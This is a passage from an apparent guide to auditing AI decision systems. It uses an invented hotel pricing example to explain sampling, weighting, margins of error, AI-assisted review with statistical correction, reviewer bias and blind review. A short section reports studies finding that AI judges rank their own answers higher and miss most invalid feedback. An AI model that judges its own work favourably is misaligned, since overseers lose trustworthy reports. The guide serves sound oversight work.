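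The second experiment covered the whole product range and blocked all changes in the treated group for 13 days. Among products that managers had tried to change, revenue fell by 38 percent, with no statistically significant effect on profit. But the changes differed in quality, and blocking the better-rated half reduced profit. Both experiments were also too short to measure the cost of clothes left unsold at the end of a season, one of the problems managers cut prices to avoid.

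People may add the most value in unusual cases. In *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions*, an aluminium retailer showed its salespeople prices from a model of their own past decisions, and profit on those quotes rose by 11 percent. The researchers estimated that the model would usually earn more than the salespeople, but less on unusual or complex quotes. Even in routine work, overrides aren't always a problem. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI, and Me*, tested AI investment advice at a large European savings bank and found no evidence that bankers overrode it inefficiently.

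A correction can also introduce new harm. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, cites a study by Stevenson and Doleac in which race was among the factors that predicted when judges departed from an algorithm's sentencing advice. The review also cites evidence that some judges do better than the algorithm. Reviewers should therefore compare how often, and in which direction, staff correct decisions about different groups of people.

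### How to audit a correction

An auditor needs the original output, the change, the reason for it and the later outcome. If the hotel's database keeps only the final price, a corrected decision looks the same as an accepted one. A useful entry might record that the system recommended €120, the manager set €140 on Tuesday morning because a rugby club had asked about rooms, and the room sold without complaint.

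Managers should give the reason when they make the change, before they know how it turned out. A menu of reasons saves time, but people in a hurry may pick the first option, so a few words of their own are more useful. Reviewers can then check the reason against the facts, for example by asking whether the rugby club called.

HSMAI's report suggests judging overrides by average room rate and revenue per available room. These figures can help identify managers who price badly out of habit, but they also count against a manager who gives up revenue to prevent a harm.

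A single correction is rarely conclusive, so reviewers should group corrections by product, day, direction and person to find repeats. Suppose that 140 of the invented hotel's 1,000 corrections raise the same cheap weekend rate from about €90 to about €115. The hotel sells fewer rooms on those nights and earns less, so the corrections failed if judged by revenue. The managers usually give "market conditions" as the reason, which explains little. But three of them have been making the change independently, so it is probably not just one person's habit.

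When the reviewers ask, the managers say that the cheap rate attracts groups who keep other guests awake. The reviewers then find 40 cases in which a stand-in accepted the cheap rate while the managers were away. Front-desk staff noted noise in 14 of the 40, compared with 7 of the 140 cases where a manager had raised the price. The 40 cases might cover only a few weekends and a few loud parties, so the hotel should check further before it changes the system.

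Noise complaints had stayed low across the hotel because managers kept preventing them. Automating prices to earn more revenue would have raised booked revenue but removed that protection.

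## Drawing the sample: size, strata and weights

The invented hotel can't review 10,000 price recommendations, but a few hundred are enough if reviewers select them in a way that lets them estimate results for all 10,000. GAO's *Using Probability, Nonprobability, and Certainty Samples* (2009), guidance from the audit office of the US Congress, requires every case to have a known chance of selection above zero for such estimates. Hand-picked cases can illustrate a problem or prove that a weakness exists, but they don't show how common it is. If the hotel had only 80 recommendations, it could review them all.

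### Listing every decision

The sampling frame is the list of decisions from which reviewers draw the sample. A decision missing from the list can't be selected, so the results don't apply to it. HHS OIG's *Statistical Sampling* (2018), a toolkit for health-care fraud investigators from the US health department's inspector general, gives the example of a database that contains only 1,000 of the 1,500 relevant claims. A sample from that database supports an estimate for those 1,000 claims, but not for all 1,500.

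An auditor can easily draw the sample from a list that omits some of the AI's decisions. A payment company's list of completed payments leaves out every payment its system blocked, and a hotel's list of final room prices leaves out the recommendations that managers rejected. The hotel should therefore take the list from the pricing system's own log and check that the total matches an independent count.

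The toolkit describes several mistakes that are hard to repair later:

- If a claim appears twice in the frame, it has twice the chance of selection. Deleting the duplicates after drawing the sample doesn't solve this.
- A team finds that 5 of its 40 sampled claims had been cancelled, drops them, and calculates from the other 35. But the frame still contains other cancelled claims, so the sample no longer matches it.
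- A team plans to review 100 claims, finds errors in 9 of the first 10, and decides that 30 will do. Standard formulas assume that nobody changes the sample size after seeing results.

HHS OIG also advises investigators to number the frame, keep a copy, and record the random seed, a number that lets anyone regenerate the same selection. This prevents a manager who dislikes the results from quietly drawing another sample.

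### Strata, chances and weights

A simple random sample of 400 hotel decisions would include about 40 corrected ones, too few to say much about corrections. The hotel can guarantee more by dividing the frame into strata, groups that it samples separately:

1. Put every decision into exactly one stratum, here accepted, rejected or corrected.
2. Choose how many decisions to review in each stratum.
3. Draw that many at random within the stratum. If it holds *N* decisions and reviewers draw *n*, each has a chance of *n*/*N*.
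4. Give each sampled decision a weight of *N*/*n*, the number of decisions it stands for.
5. Add up the weights of the harmful decisions and divide by the total number of decisions in the frame.

*A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (2024) describes the Horvitz-Thompson estimator as an average of the reviewed cases, reweighted by their chances of selection. *Governance by Evidence* (2025) used strata and weights to check an automated system that had classified 19,405 research records from two databases. People checked 1,000 records, drawn from each database in proportion to its size, so each checked record represented about 19 records in the full set. The researchers then used the error rates from this check to correct the system's totals.

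The invented hotel reviews 400 decisions:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Corrected | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 7,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Reviewed | 150 | 150 | 100 | 400 |
| Weight of each reviewed decision | 46.7 | 13.3 | 10 | |
| Harm or likely harm found | 6 | 15 | 5 | 26 |
| Rate among those reviewed | 4% | 10% | 5% | 6.5% |
| Estimated number in the whole | 280 | 200 | 50 | 530 |

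The table includes likely harm because, for rejected and corrected decisions, reviewers can only judge whether the original recommendation would probably have done harm. The estimate of 530 therefore counts harmful or likely harmful recommendations, whether or not they were accepted. Only about 280 of them were accepted and took effect unchanged.

The raw rate is 26 out of 400, or 6.5 percent, while the weighted rate is 530 out of 10,000, or 5.3 percent. The raw rate is too high because rejected decisions, which have the highest rate of harm, make up 37.5 percent of the sample but only 20 percent of all decisions.

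A raw rate also changes when reviewers change the mix of decisions they sample. Suppose the hotel next reviews 100 accepted, 200 rejected and 100 corrected decisions, and the rate of harm in each stratum stays the same. Reviewers find 4, 20 and 5 harmful cases, and the raw rate rises to 7.25 percent. If they review 250, 50 and 100 instead, it falls to 5 percent. The weighted rate is 5.3 percent in both cases, but a manager who compared the raw rates would think the system had become worse or better when it had not changed.

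To find the margin of error, the hotel calculates the following for each stratum and adds up the three results:

(share of all decisions)² × rate × (1 − rate) ÷ number reviewed

The square root of the sum is the standard error, about 1.24 percentage points. Multiplying it by 1.96 gives a 95 percent margin of about 2.4 points, so the range runs from about 2.9 to 7.7 percent, or roughly 290 to 770 recommendations. Across many repeated samples, about 95 percent of ranges calculated this way would contain the true rate. The margin accounts only for chance in which cases were drawn, so if reviewers misjudge cases, the true rate may lie outside the range.

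### How many cases to review

The hotel may want to know how likely a sample is to include a certain harm at all. If the harm occurs in a share *p* of decisions, one randomly chosen decision is free of it with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* chosen decisions are free of it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of meeting at least one case is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Share of decisions with the harm | Cases needed for a 95% chance of meeting one |
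|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

The formula applies to a random sample from one large group, so the hotel has to use it separately for each stratum. The 150 accepted decisions it sampled have a 78 percent chance of including at least one case of a harm that affects 1 percent of all accepted decisions. If reviewers notice the harm in only half the cases where it occurs, they need to review 598 decisions rather than 299 for a 95 percent chance of noticing it at least once.

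The same reasoning helps interpret a sample in which nobody finds the harm. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, explained to surgeons a rule that the statistician Hanley had published in 1983. If an event doesn't occur in *n* cases, the upper limit of the 95 percent confidence interval for its true rate is about 3/*n*. The rule comes from solving (1 − rate)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives the rate at which a sample would have only a 5 percent chance of containing no events. It works well for samples of more than about 30 cases and is close even at 20, where it gives 15 percent instead of the exact 14.

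Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. Depending on the series, the results were compatible with a risk as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100. Similarly, if the hotel finds no overbooking among its 150 accepted decisions, the true rate is probably below 2 percent. But 2 percent of 7,000 decisions is 140, so the hotel shouldn't report that overbooking never happens.

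The size of the frame has little effect on precision. According to HHS OIG, a sample of 100 gives a margin of 9.5 percent for a frame of 1,000 items and 10 percent for a frame of 100 trillion. A bank with a million decisions therefore doesn't need a sample a hundred times the hotel's. But halving the margin takes about four times as many reviews, so the hotel would have to review 1,600 decisions to reduce its margin from 2.4 points to 1.2.

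### Dividing the sample among the strata

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the division of reviews among groups matters. The researchers took 8,000 exam questions that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had answered, grouped the answers by the model's stated confidence, and simulated 5,000 audits of 200 answers each. Reviewing equal numbers from each group gave a typical error of 4.56 percentage points in the estimated accuracy. Sampling in proportion to group size reduced it to 2.46. Most of the answers were in a few large groups, so equal numbers wasted reviews on small groups that barely affected the overall estimate.

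Another method, Neyman allocation, assigns more reviews to strata that are large or have more varied results. In the simulation it did only slightly better than proportional sampling, with an error of 2.41 points, even though the researchers gave it the true variation. An auditor wouldn't know the true variation but can estimate it from a small pilot. *CleanScore* (2026), which sets out an audit method for AI benchmarks, warns that the allocation must be based on pilot data, not the results of the final audit.

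The hotel's division is a compromise. With a proportional sample of 280, 80 and 40, its overall margin would shrink from 2.4 to 2.2 points, but its margin for the rejected decisions would grow from 4.8 to 6.6 points, and for the corrected ones from 4.3 to 6.8. Since the hotel wants to learn about each kind of decision, a slightly less precise total seems acceptable. An organisation that needs only the total should sample roughly in proportion.

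### Random cases and high-risk cases

Reviewers found no harm in 374 of the hotel's 400 sampled cases, so random sampling can seem wasteful. They could instead pick the cases that look most dangerous, such as large price rises or low-confidence decisions.

Reviewers who pick high-risk cases find more harm per hour, but only of the kinds that someone already suspects. Choi and colleagues warn that focusing on low-confidence answers can miss errors among the confident ones. Suppose a system has low confidence in 1,000 decisions, of which 20 percent are harmful, and high confidence in 9,000, of which 4 percent are harmful. The low-confidence group contains 200 harmful decisions and the high-confidence group 360. A reviewer who reads only the low-confidence cases will find harm five times as often as one who reads only the high-confidence cases, but will miss almost two-thirds of the harmful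 decisions.

Cases picked because they look risky also can't be added to the random sample when estimating the overall rate of harm. Suppose the hotel reviews 50 extra recommendations that raised the price by more than a quarter, and finds harm in 15. Adding these to the random sample gives 41 harmful cases in 450, or 9.1 percent, which isn't the rate for any group the hotel cares about. If the hotel wants large price rises to count towards the total, it can make them a stratum before the draw, select from them at random, and give them their own weight.

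Tax authorities face the same choice because they want audits to recover money but also need to know how much tax people underpay overall. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022) studied how the US Internal Revenue Service might select audits to do both. Models trained only on randomly chosen audits were worse at picking productive cases than models that also learned from targeted audits. The researchers cautioned that targeted audits could worsen existing biases unless analysts correct for how the cases were chosen.

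A review therefore needs a random sample to estimate rates and find unexpected harms, and a separate set of high-risk cases to investigate known harms. The random sample also tests the rule used to select the high-risk cases. If reviewers keep finding harm in randomly sampled cases that the rule classifies as safe, the rule needs to change.

### Waiting for outcomes

As with the new booking page, reviewers have to wait until cancellations have had time to appear. HHS OIG similarly advises investigators to use claims that have reached their final status.

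But reviewing only finished cases can be misleading. Suppose guests make 100 hotel bookings for dates over the next six months, and 20 will eventually cancel. After one month, 10 have cancelled and 20 have completed their stay. The cancellation rate among these 30 finished bookings is 33 percent, well above the eventual 20 percent. If the hotel counts the 70 open bookings as successes, the rate is 10 percent, half the eventual rate.

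The solution is to choose a period of decisions and wait until problems have had the same time to appear for each one. For the hotel, this might be 30 days after the arrival date, which leaves time for refunds and reviews. A lender may have to wait years for defaults, and by then it may have replaced the system. It can instead review the records soon after the decisions, use missed payments as an early sign, and add the defaults to the same sample later. Drawing the sample early also lets the lender preserve the records before anyone deletes or overwrites them.

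No amount of waiting will supply the outcome of a refusal, unless the organisation has used random release or investigated the case afresh.

### Sampling decisions, customers or days

HHS OIG lists several possible units for a health-care audit, including a single line on a claim, a whole claim, a patient, and a date of service. The choice of unit affects which harms reviewers can see.

Sampling individual decisions is simplest and suits harms that appear in a single file. Sampling customers, and reviewing all the decisions about each, can reveal harm that builds up across decisions. For example, a bank's system might approve ten small loans to one person who could afford any one of them but not all ten. Sampling days suits harms that come from crowding, such as the five coach parties booked for one evening, because the reviewer sees all the sales together.

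The unit also determines what the percentage means. In a small sample of decisions, a customer with ten decisions is about ten times as likely to appear as a customer with one. The hotel has to adjust for this difference to estimate the share of customers harmed.

Sampling by day gives less information per decision than sampling decisions separately, because decisions made for the same day resemble one another. The hotel prices about 111 rooms a day, so 20 days would contain about 2,220 decisions. The usual adjustment divides this number by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number of decisions per day and *r* measures how alike they are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Even if *r* is only 0.05, the 2,220 decisions give about as much information as 340 drawn separately.

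HHS OIG considers a random sample of claims valid even if it includes several from one patient, though some statisticians have argued otherwise. If a frame contains 1,000 wrong claims from one patient and 500 correct ones from another, a random sample will still estimate the share of wrong claims properly, because each claim has the same chance of selection. However, a reviewer should notice that all the errors involve the same patient, since they may have a single cause.

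### Testing many groups at once

After estimating the overall rate, reviewers will want to know whether some groups fare worse. If the hotel tests 20 independent groups, each with a 5 percent false-alarm rate, it has a 64 percent chance of at least one false alarm even if no group is worse off.

The Holm correction reduces this risk. An analyst with 18 tests sorts them by p-value, which measures how surprising a result would be if there were no real difference. The smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/18, or about 0.003, the next below 0.05/17, and so on until one fails. That result and all those after it count as inconclusive. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, applied this correction to 18 comparisons between successive versions of AI models, and only two remained statistically significant.

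Correcting for multiple comparisons makes real differences harder to find, particularly in small samples. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, compared eight versions of an AI model's instructions, which gives 28 pairs. With 20 test cases, a cautious method found almost no differences. With 80, it ruled out the worst version 97 percent of the time.

The hotel should therefore choose a few groups before looking at the results, and treat any other pattern as a lead to check in a new sample. It should also sample any small group it cares about as a separate stratum. If 2 percent of its decisions concern guests with disabilities, a random sample of 400 will include only about eight such decisions.

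### Letting an AI model read everything

An AI model can read all 10,000 decisions, which no team of people could afford to do. It will make mistakes, but the hotel can measure those mistakes on a random sample that people have also reviewed, and subtract them. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed this into a general method. They note that its simplest form is what survey statisticians already knew as the difference estimator:

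corrected rate = AI's rate for all cases − (AI's rate in the sample − people's rate in the sample)

Suppose the hotel tries this with a simple random sample of 400. The AI reviewer flags 600 of the 10,000 decisions, or 6 percent. In the sample it flags 28, or 7 percent, while people find harm in 24, or 6 percent. The AI reviewer overstates harm by about 1 percentage point, so subtracting 1 point from its overall 6 percent gives a corrected rate of 5 percent. People's verdicts alone would have put the rate at 6 percent, because the sample happened to contain a larger share of flagged cases than the full set of decisions.

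The method can also narrow the range. The 95 percent margin is:

1.96 × √(variance of the AI's errors ÷ sample size + variance of the AI's verdicts ÷ number of all cases)

If the AI reviewer raised 6 false alarms in the sample and missed 2 harmful cases, the margin would be about 1.5 points, compared with 2.3 for the human verdicts alone. A worse AI reviewer may not help. With 20 false alarms and 4 misses, the margin would be 2.4 points, slightly wider than for the human verdicts alone. A later version of the method, PPI++, avoids most of this problem by giving less weight to a less accurate AI reviewer. With a stratified sample, the hotel would do the calculation in each stratum and combine the results, weighting each by its stratum's share of all decisions.

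### Why the correction is necessary

Without correction, AI reviewers are least reliable at spotting bad cases, which is what an audit most needs them to do. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 AI models judge AI-written feedback on 366 faulty student programs. The judges typically accepted more than 96 percent of the valid feedback but caught less than 25 percent of the invalid feedback.

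Only about 7.5 percent of the feedback was invalid, so failing to catch most of it hardly affected overall accuracy. Out of 1,000 pieces of feedback, 75 would be invalid. A judge that accepts 96 percent of the valid feedback and catches 25 percent of the invalid feedback is right about 91 percent of the time, yet it misses 56 of the 75 invalid pieces.

Adding more AI judges didn't solve the problem. A majority vote caught only 19.2 percent of the invalid feedback, and rejecting feedback whenever at least four judges objected caught 30.9 percent. Extra votes may add so little because a model repeats its mistakes. Yang and colleagues found this with a small model, which was right 46.3 percent of the time with one verdict per case, 47.5 percent with a majority vote of three and 48.2 percent with a majority vote of five. Larger models were less biased, but even the newest in one series changed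 14.7 percent of its verdicts when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers.

AI judges may also favour their own work. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models answer 620 questions from doctors and then rank all the answers with authorship hidden. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other models ranked them, by 1.22 places out of eight on average. Since the comparison used the same answers, their quality can't explain the gap.

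Researchers disagree about how much of this is real favouritism. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) cites research that attributes about 90 percent of measured self-preference to judges' uncertainty on hard cases. Even so, it takes little effort to choose an AI reviewer from a different developer than the system under review.

The correction is needed even when the AI judge agrees closely with people. In simulations, Arawjo found that for scores on a scale, the risk of a false finding was often highest when AI and human scores agreed almost perfectly. A judge can rank cases much as people do and still score one group slightly too harshly, and in a large dataset that slight bias looks like a clear result. For example, an AI reviewer at the hotel might rate cases as more harmful when the front desk wrote longer notes. If the weekend staff write longer notes,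 weekend prices will seem more harmful than they are.

### What the human sample has to be like

Arawjo recommends having people judge at least 30 randomly chosen cases for each group that the audit compares, with 15 as an absolute minimum. Nobody should use these cases to improve the AI reviewer's instructions. If someone adjusts the instructions until the AI agrees with people on these cases, the AI will make smaller errors on them than on other cases, and a correction based on them will be too small.

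Arawjo also gives a formula for the number of human verdicts that the combined method is worth:

*n* ÷ (1 − ρ² × (1 − *n*/*N*))

Here *n* is the number of cases people judged, *N* is the total number of cases, and ρ² is the squared correlation between AI and human verdicts. With 400 of 10,000 cases judged and a ρ² of 0.4, the hotel's 400 human verdicts would be as informative as about 650. Arawjo considers an AI reviewer worthwhile when ρ² is at least about 0.4 and not worth using when it is below 0.2.

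Using an AI reviewer may save less human labelling than it seems. Choi and colleagues had eight AI models judge one another's answers on the exam questions, and corrected the verdicts using each judge's error rates. The method needed fewer human labels than a direct random audit in only 6 of the 56 pairings, and in none on a second exam that included images. It differs from prediction-powered inference and was tested only on multiple-choice questions, so the result may not carry over to a hotel. Still, an organisation should try an AI reviewer on a pilot before cutting its human sample. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) adds that planners who treat AI verdicts as human ones will choose too small a sample.

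The human verdicts also need to cover decisions made by the system under review. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examined what happens when analysts measure an AI judge's errors on one model and use them to correct its verdicts on another. On a set of biology questions, analysts using this method would confidently conclude that the better model was the worse one, because the judge was much better at telling right from wrong answers for one model than for the other. If the hotel's supplier releases a new version of the pricing system, the hotel should collect new human verdicts rather than reuse last year's.

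### Harms that no affordable sample finds

If one of the hotel's 10,000 recommendations does serious harm, reviewers would have to read 9,500 of them for a 95 percent chance of including it. If a company makes millions of decisions and one in 10,000 does serious harm, it would have to review about 30,000 for the same chance of including a harmful one. At 20 minutes each, that would take about 10,000 hours. Complaints, incident reports and testing before release are better ways to look for such rare harms. If the harm leaves a recognisable trace, such as a refund above €1,000, software can search every record for it.

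Other harms are common but don't show up in any single decision. Suppose the pricing system charges guests who book by phone app €3 more on average than guests who book on a computer. Room prices vary far more from day to day, so a reviewer could read hundreds of cases and find every price reasonable. An analyst who compared all 10,000 prices, accounting for room type and date, would see the difference.

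## Judging a case and showing that the system caused the harm

For each sampled case, reviewers have to decide whether the decision was sound, whether anyone was harmed, and whether the system caused the harm. The answers can differ. Suppose the invented hotel's system prices a room at €165 on Monday, a rail strike begins on Friday, and the guest cancels. The price was still sensible given what anyone knew on Monday. In another case, the system sells a family a room too small for a cot. The stay goes well because the baby happens to sleep in the parents' bed, but the decision was poor and the next family may have a bad night.

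### How the ending changes the verdict

Reviewers who know how a case ended find it hard to judge the decision fairly. *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation* (Van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two biases. Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, after learning the outcome, that one could have predicted it. Outcome bias is the tendency to let the outcome unfairly affect one's judgement of the decision.

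*Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias* (Plaum, Visser and colleagues, 2024) measured outcome and hindsight bias in an experiment with 191 Dutch emergency physicians and general practitioners. They all read the same descriptions of care, but the researchers randomly told them that the patient had done well or badly, or told them nothing about the outcome. The table gives the share of physicians who rated the care as adequate.

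| Case, with the quality of care set in advance | Told of a bad outcome | Told nothing | Told of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain, good care | 44% | 84% | 88% |
| Injury, below-average care | 9% | 31% | 43% |
| Chest pain, poor care | 5% | 8% | 24% |

A good outcome also made poor care look better, which matters when auditors review apparent successes. The outcome did not affect ratings in a fourth case, a patient with a headache who received excellent care. Physicians also showed hindsight bias. Those who knew that the patient with abdominal pain had done badly put the chance of a bad outcome at 32 percent on average, compared with 15 percent among those not told the outcome. Years of experience made no difference to the quality ratings.

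Asking reviewers to explain their judgments doesn't seem to stop the outcome from influencing them. Van Sassen and colleagues asked 62 supervisors to mark trainee doctors' decisions out of 10, where 6 is a pass. The average mark was 6.26 when the patient recovered and 5.25 when the same decision ended badly. The supervisors then wrote feedback and marked the cases again, but their marks did not change significantly. About 97 percent of their comments concerned the trainee's reasoning, so a reader of the comments would have had little reason to suspect that the outcome had influenced the marks.

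The effect isn't limited to doctors. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a survey dataset covering more than 2,000 people, repeats a 1988 experiment by Baron and Hershey about a heart operation. On a scale from −3 to 3, people rated the decision to operate at 1.66 when the patient lived and 0.88 when the patient died, even though the operation that failed had the lower risk of death (2 percent, compared with 8 percent for the one that succeeded).

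It can be reasonable for reviewers to adjust their judgment of a decision after learning the outcome, because a bad outcome may be evidence that the case was riskier than it looked. But one cancellation is very weak evidence that a price was wrong. Reviewers also can't ignore outcomes altogether, since they are looking for harm. The best solution is for the reviewer to first judge the decision from the information available at the time, record a verdict that nobody can change, and then see what happened.

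### A review form

A form makes reviewers answer the same questions about every case. The table shows one for the invented hotel, filled in for a family that booked a double room.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What was known at the time? | The booking listed two adults and a baby. The hotel had the room's size on file, but the pricing system didn't use it. |
| Was the decision reasonable on that information? | It was reasonable for filling the room, but the system ignored a fact that the hotel had. |
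| *The reviewer records these answers before reading on.* | |
| What happened later? | The cot didn't fit, and the front desk moved the family at 9 p.m. |
| Who bore the cost? | The family, and a receptionist who spent 40 minutes on the move. |
| Did the headline metric count it? | No. Booked revenue includes the full price of the stay. |
| Did anything else go wrong that the form doesn't ask about? | Two other guests waited half an hour to check in, and one of them missed dinner. |

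Reviewers ask about cost so that they look beyond the customer, and about the headline metric so that they can separate side effects from losses managers can already see.

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, used a much more detailed form to evaluate AI Consult, a tool built on an OpenAI model that checks clinicians' notes during a visit and warns of possible mistakes. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), physicians rated four parts of each visit from 1 to 5: the patient's history, the tests, the diagnosis and the treatment. A 1 or 2 meant a clinically important error. For each part, the physicians also ticked specific failures on a list, such as a missing diagnosis. Three of the researchers had agreed on an example of every score to help the physicians use the scale consistently.

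A list makes it easy to count failures, but it covers only those that somebody has already thought of. Penda's experience with an earlier version of the tool suggests why an open question is worth the extra reading. Its quality team scored the tool's advice in 100 randomly chosen cases and also wrote notes on what clinicians had done with it. The scores were high, but the notes showed that clinicians had often ignored correct and useful advice. Penda made this one of the main problems it worked on in the next version.

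The questions reviewers are asked also affect which harms they report. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of 1,469 records from the same clinics, dating from July to September 2024. Physicians found that the AI's guidance followed local guidelines in 1,455 cases, or 99 percent, but included actively harmful recommendations in 115. The guidance therefore followed the guidelines in at least 101 of the harmful cases, and a form that asked only about guidelines would have missed them.

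Penda's quality team, which had helped develop the tool, had found no harmful advice in the 99 cases it could score. If the true rate had been 7.8 percent, as in the later review, the chance of finding none would have been about 1 in 3,000. The tool may have changed between the two reviews, but the reviewers may also have differed in what they considered harmful.

### Blind review and agreement between reviewers

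In a blind review, the reviewer doesn't know what the system decided or who produced the work. This prevents reviewers from judging a decision by their opinion of AI. Korom and colleagues gave 108 physicians a random sample of 5,666 visits by clinicians who either had or didn't have AI Consult. The physicians didn't know which group each visit came from or that the study concerned an AI tool.

Blinding can fail if reviewers can tell from the work who produced it. If the hotel's software sets prices such as €163 and managers always round to the nearest €5, a reviewer will soon learn to tell the software's prices from the managers'. The hotel could round all the prices before the review. It could also ask reviewers to guess who set each price, and check whether they guess better than chance.

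Two reviewers should judge at least some of the cases independently, without discussing them first. Suppose two reviewers each read the same 100 hotel decisions and each find harm in 10, but they agree on only 5 of these. They both find no harm in 85 cases, so they agree on 90 percent of the total. That sounds impressive, but two people who each flagged 10 cases at random would agree on about 82 percent, because most cases would go unflagged by both. Kappa is a measure that corrects for this:

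kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa here is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

Two physicians rated 1,387 of the Penda visits. Their agreement beyond chance (kappa) on whether a visit contained an error ranged from 0.22 for treatment to 0.29 for tests, even though they had training, example cases and regular sessions for questions. Trained experts can evidently disagree a lot about whether a decision was wrong, so one reviewer's verdict is weak grounds for blaming a clinician or changing a system.

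Auditors can still use such verdicts to compare groups. If reviewers don't know which group a case came from, they will tend to make the same kinds of mistakes in both, which usually makes a real difference look smaller. Suppose 10 percent of the hotel's AI prices and 6 percent of its managers' prices cause harm, and reviewers catch 60 percent of the harmful cases but wrongly flag 5 percent of the harmless ones. They will report harm in 10.5 percent of the AI prices and 8.3 percent of the managers' prices, a gap of 2.2 points instead of 4.

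Clearer rules can improve agreement. In a study by Van Sassen's team, two doctors agreed on rules for classifying supervisors' comments, coded three supervisors' comments together and then coded ten more separately, with kappas between 0.52 and 0.74. Classifying comments was probably easier than deciding whether a treatment was wrong. When reviewers disagree about a case, a third person can settle it, but the organisation should keep the original verdicts so that it can still calculate agreement.

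Two reviewers may agree and both be too harsh. An organisation can check for this by mixing in cases it already has good reason to consider sound, as METR did with human-written code. Suppose the hotel adds 40 decisions that an earlier panel unanimously judged harmless, and reviewers flag one of them. At that rate they would raise about 10 false alarms among the 400 sampled decisions, a large part of the 26 they reported as harmful. One flag in 40 cases gives only a rough estimate of the false-alarm rate, but it is a reason to recheck the 26. Mixing in a few known bad cases tests whether reviewers are missing harm.

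### When affected people should review

People affected by a system can notice harms that experts overlook and metrics don't detect. Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues (2026), in *All Eyes on the Ranker*, held workshops in which 21 people examined search results. For the query "famous doctor", an AI ranking model got a perfect score on a standard measure of relevance. Participants agreed that the results were relevant, but one of their notes read "All dead? All men?" They also wanted to know where the articles came from and how to report a bad result.

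The same people were slow to notice a planted fault. The researchers had added keywords to a Wikipedia biography so that it appeared among the top five results for "Tylenol", a brand of painkiller. Participants became suspicious of the ranking only after the organisers prompted them several times. The researchers think the model's good performance earlier in the workshop made people trust it too much. The participants were mostly students and university staff, so other users might notice different things.

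Sometimes only the affected person can report the harm, because it is something they experience. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) asked 806 Twitter users about tweets from their own feeds. The survey mixed two sets of tweets in random order: those chosen by Twitter's ranking algorithm, which predicted what users would engage with, and the most recent tweets from accounts they followed. The algorithm's tweets were angrier and made people feel worse about their political opponents, and users did not prefer the political tweets it chose. An outside expert could have judged whether a tweet was angry, but not whether the user wanted to see it.

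Affected people should help write the list of harms, and should help review cases whenever the harm depends on how a decision felt or how it affected someone's life. For example, a hotel checking whether its rooms work for wheelchair users should have wheelchair users review stays in those rooms. Auditors still need experts to find technical faults and manipulation.

### Comparing with what would have happened anyway

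Suppose reviewers find that guests cancelled 20 of 100 bookings made at the system's prices. If guests would have cancelled 15 of the 100 at any price, the system caused a net increase of 5. Nobody can tell from the files which cancellations it caused. If the system prevented no cancellations, the chance that it caused any one of the 20 averages one in four.

The simplest way to estimate the 15 is to run the same audit on a comparison group, such as bookings at prices that managers set without the system. But the groups may differ in other ways:

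| | Bookings at the system's prices | Cancelled | Bookings at managers' prices | Cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made months ahead | 200 | 50 (25%) | 100 | 25 (25%) |
| Made in the last fortnight | 100 | 10 (10%) | 200 | 20 (10%) |
| All | 300 | 60 (20%) | 300 | 45 (15%) |

In this invented example, the whole 5-point gap arises because the system priced more of the bookings made months ahead, which guests cancel more often regardless of who set the price. The auditor can correct for this by comparing bookings made equally far ahead, but can make such corrections only for differences that the hotel has recorded.

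Random assignment also accounts for the unrecorded differences. Penda gave AI Consult to a random half of the clinicians in each clinic, and reviewers judged visits from both groups. Korom and colleagues found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. Their figures imply that about 49 percent of visits with the tool contained a treatment error, compared with 57 percent without it. An auditor who read only the visits with the tool might have seen treatment errors in about half of them and concluded that the tool was dangerous. OpenAI funded the study and selected the physicians who reviewed the visits, but random assignment and blinding made it harder for anyone's preferences to affect the result.

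Penda also ran the tool in shadow mode for the clinicians who didn't have it, recording the warnings it would have given without showing them to anyone. An auditor can then compare visits that triggered a warning in one group with visits that would have triggered one in the other. A hotel could similarly have its software calculate prices for rooms that managers price without its help.

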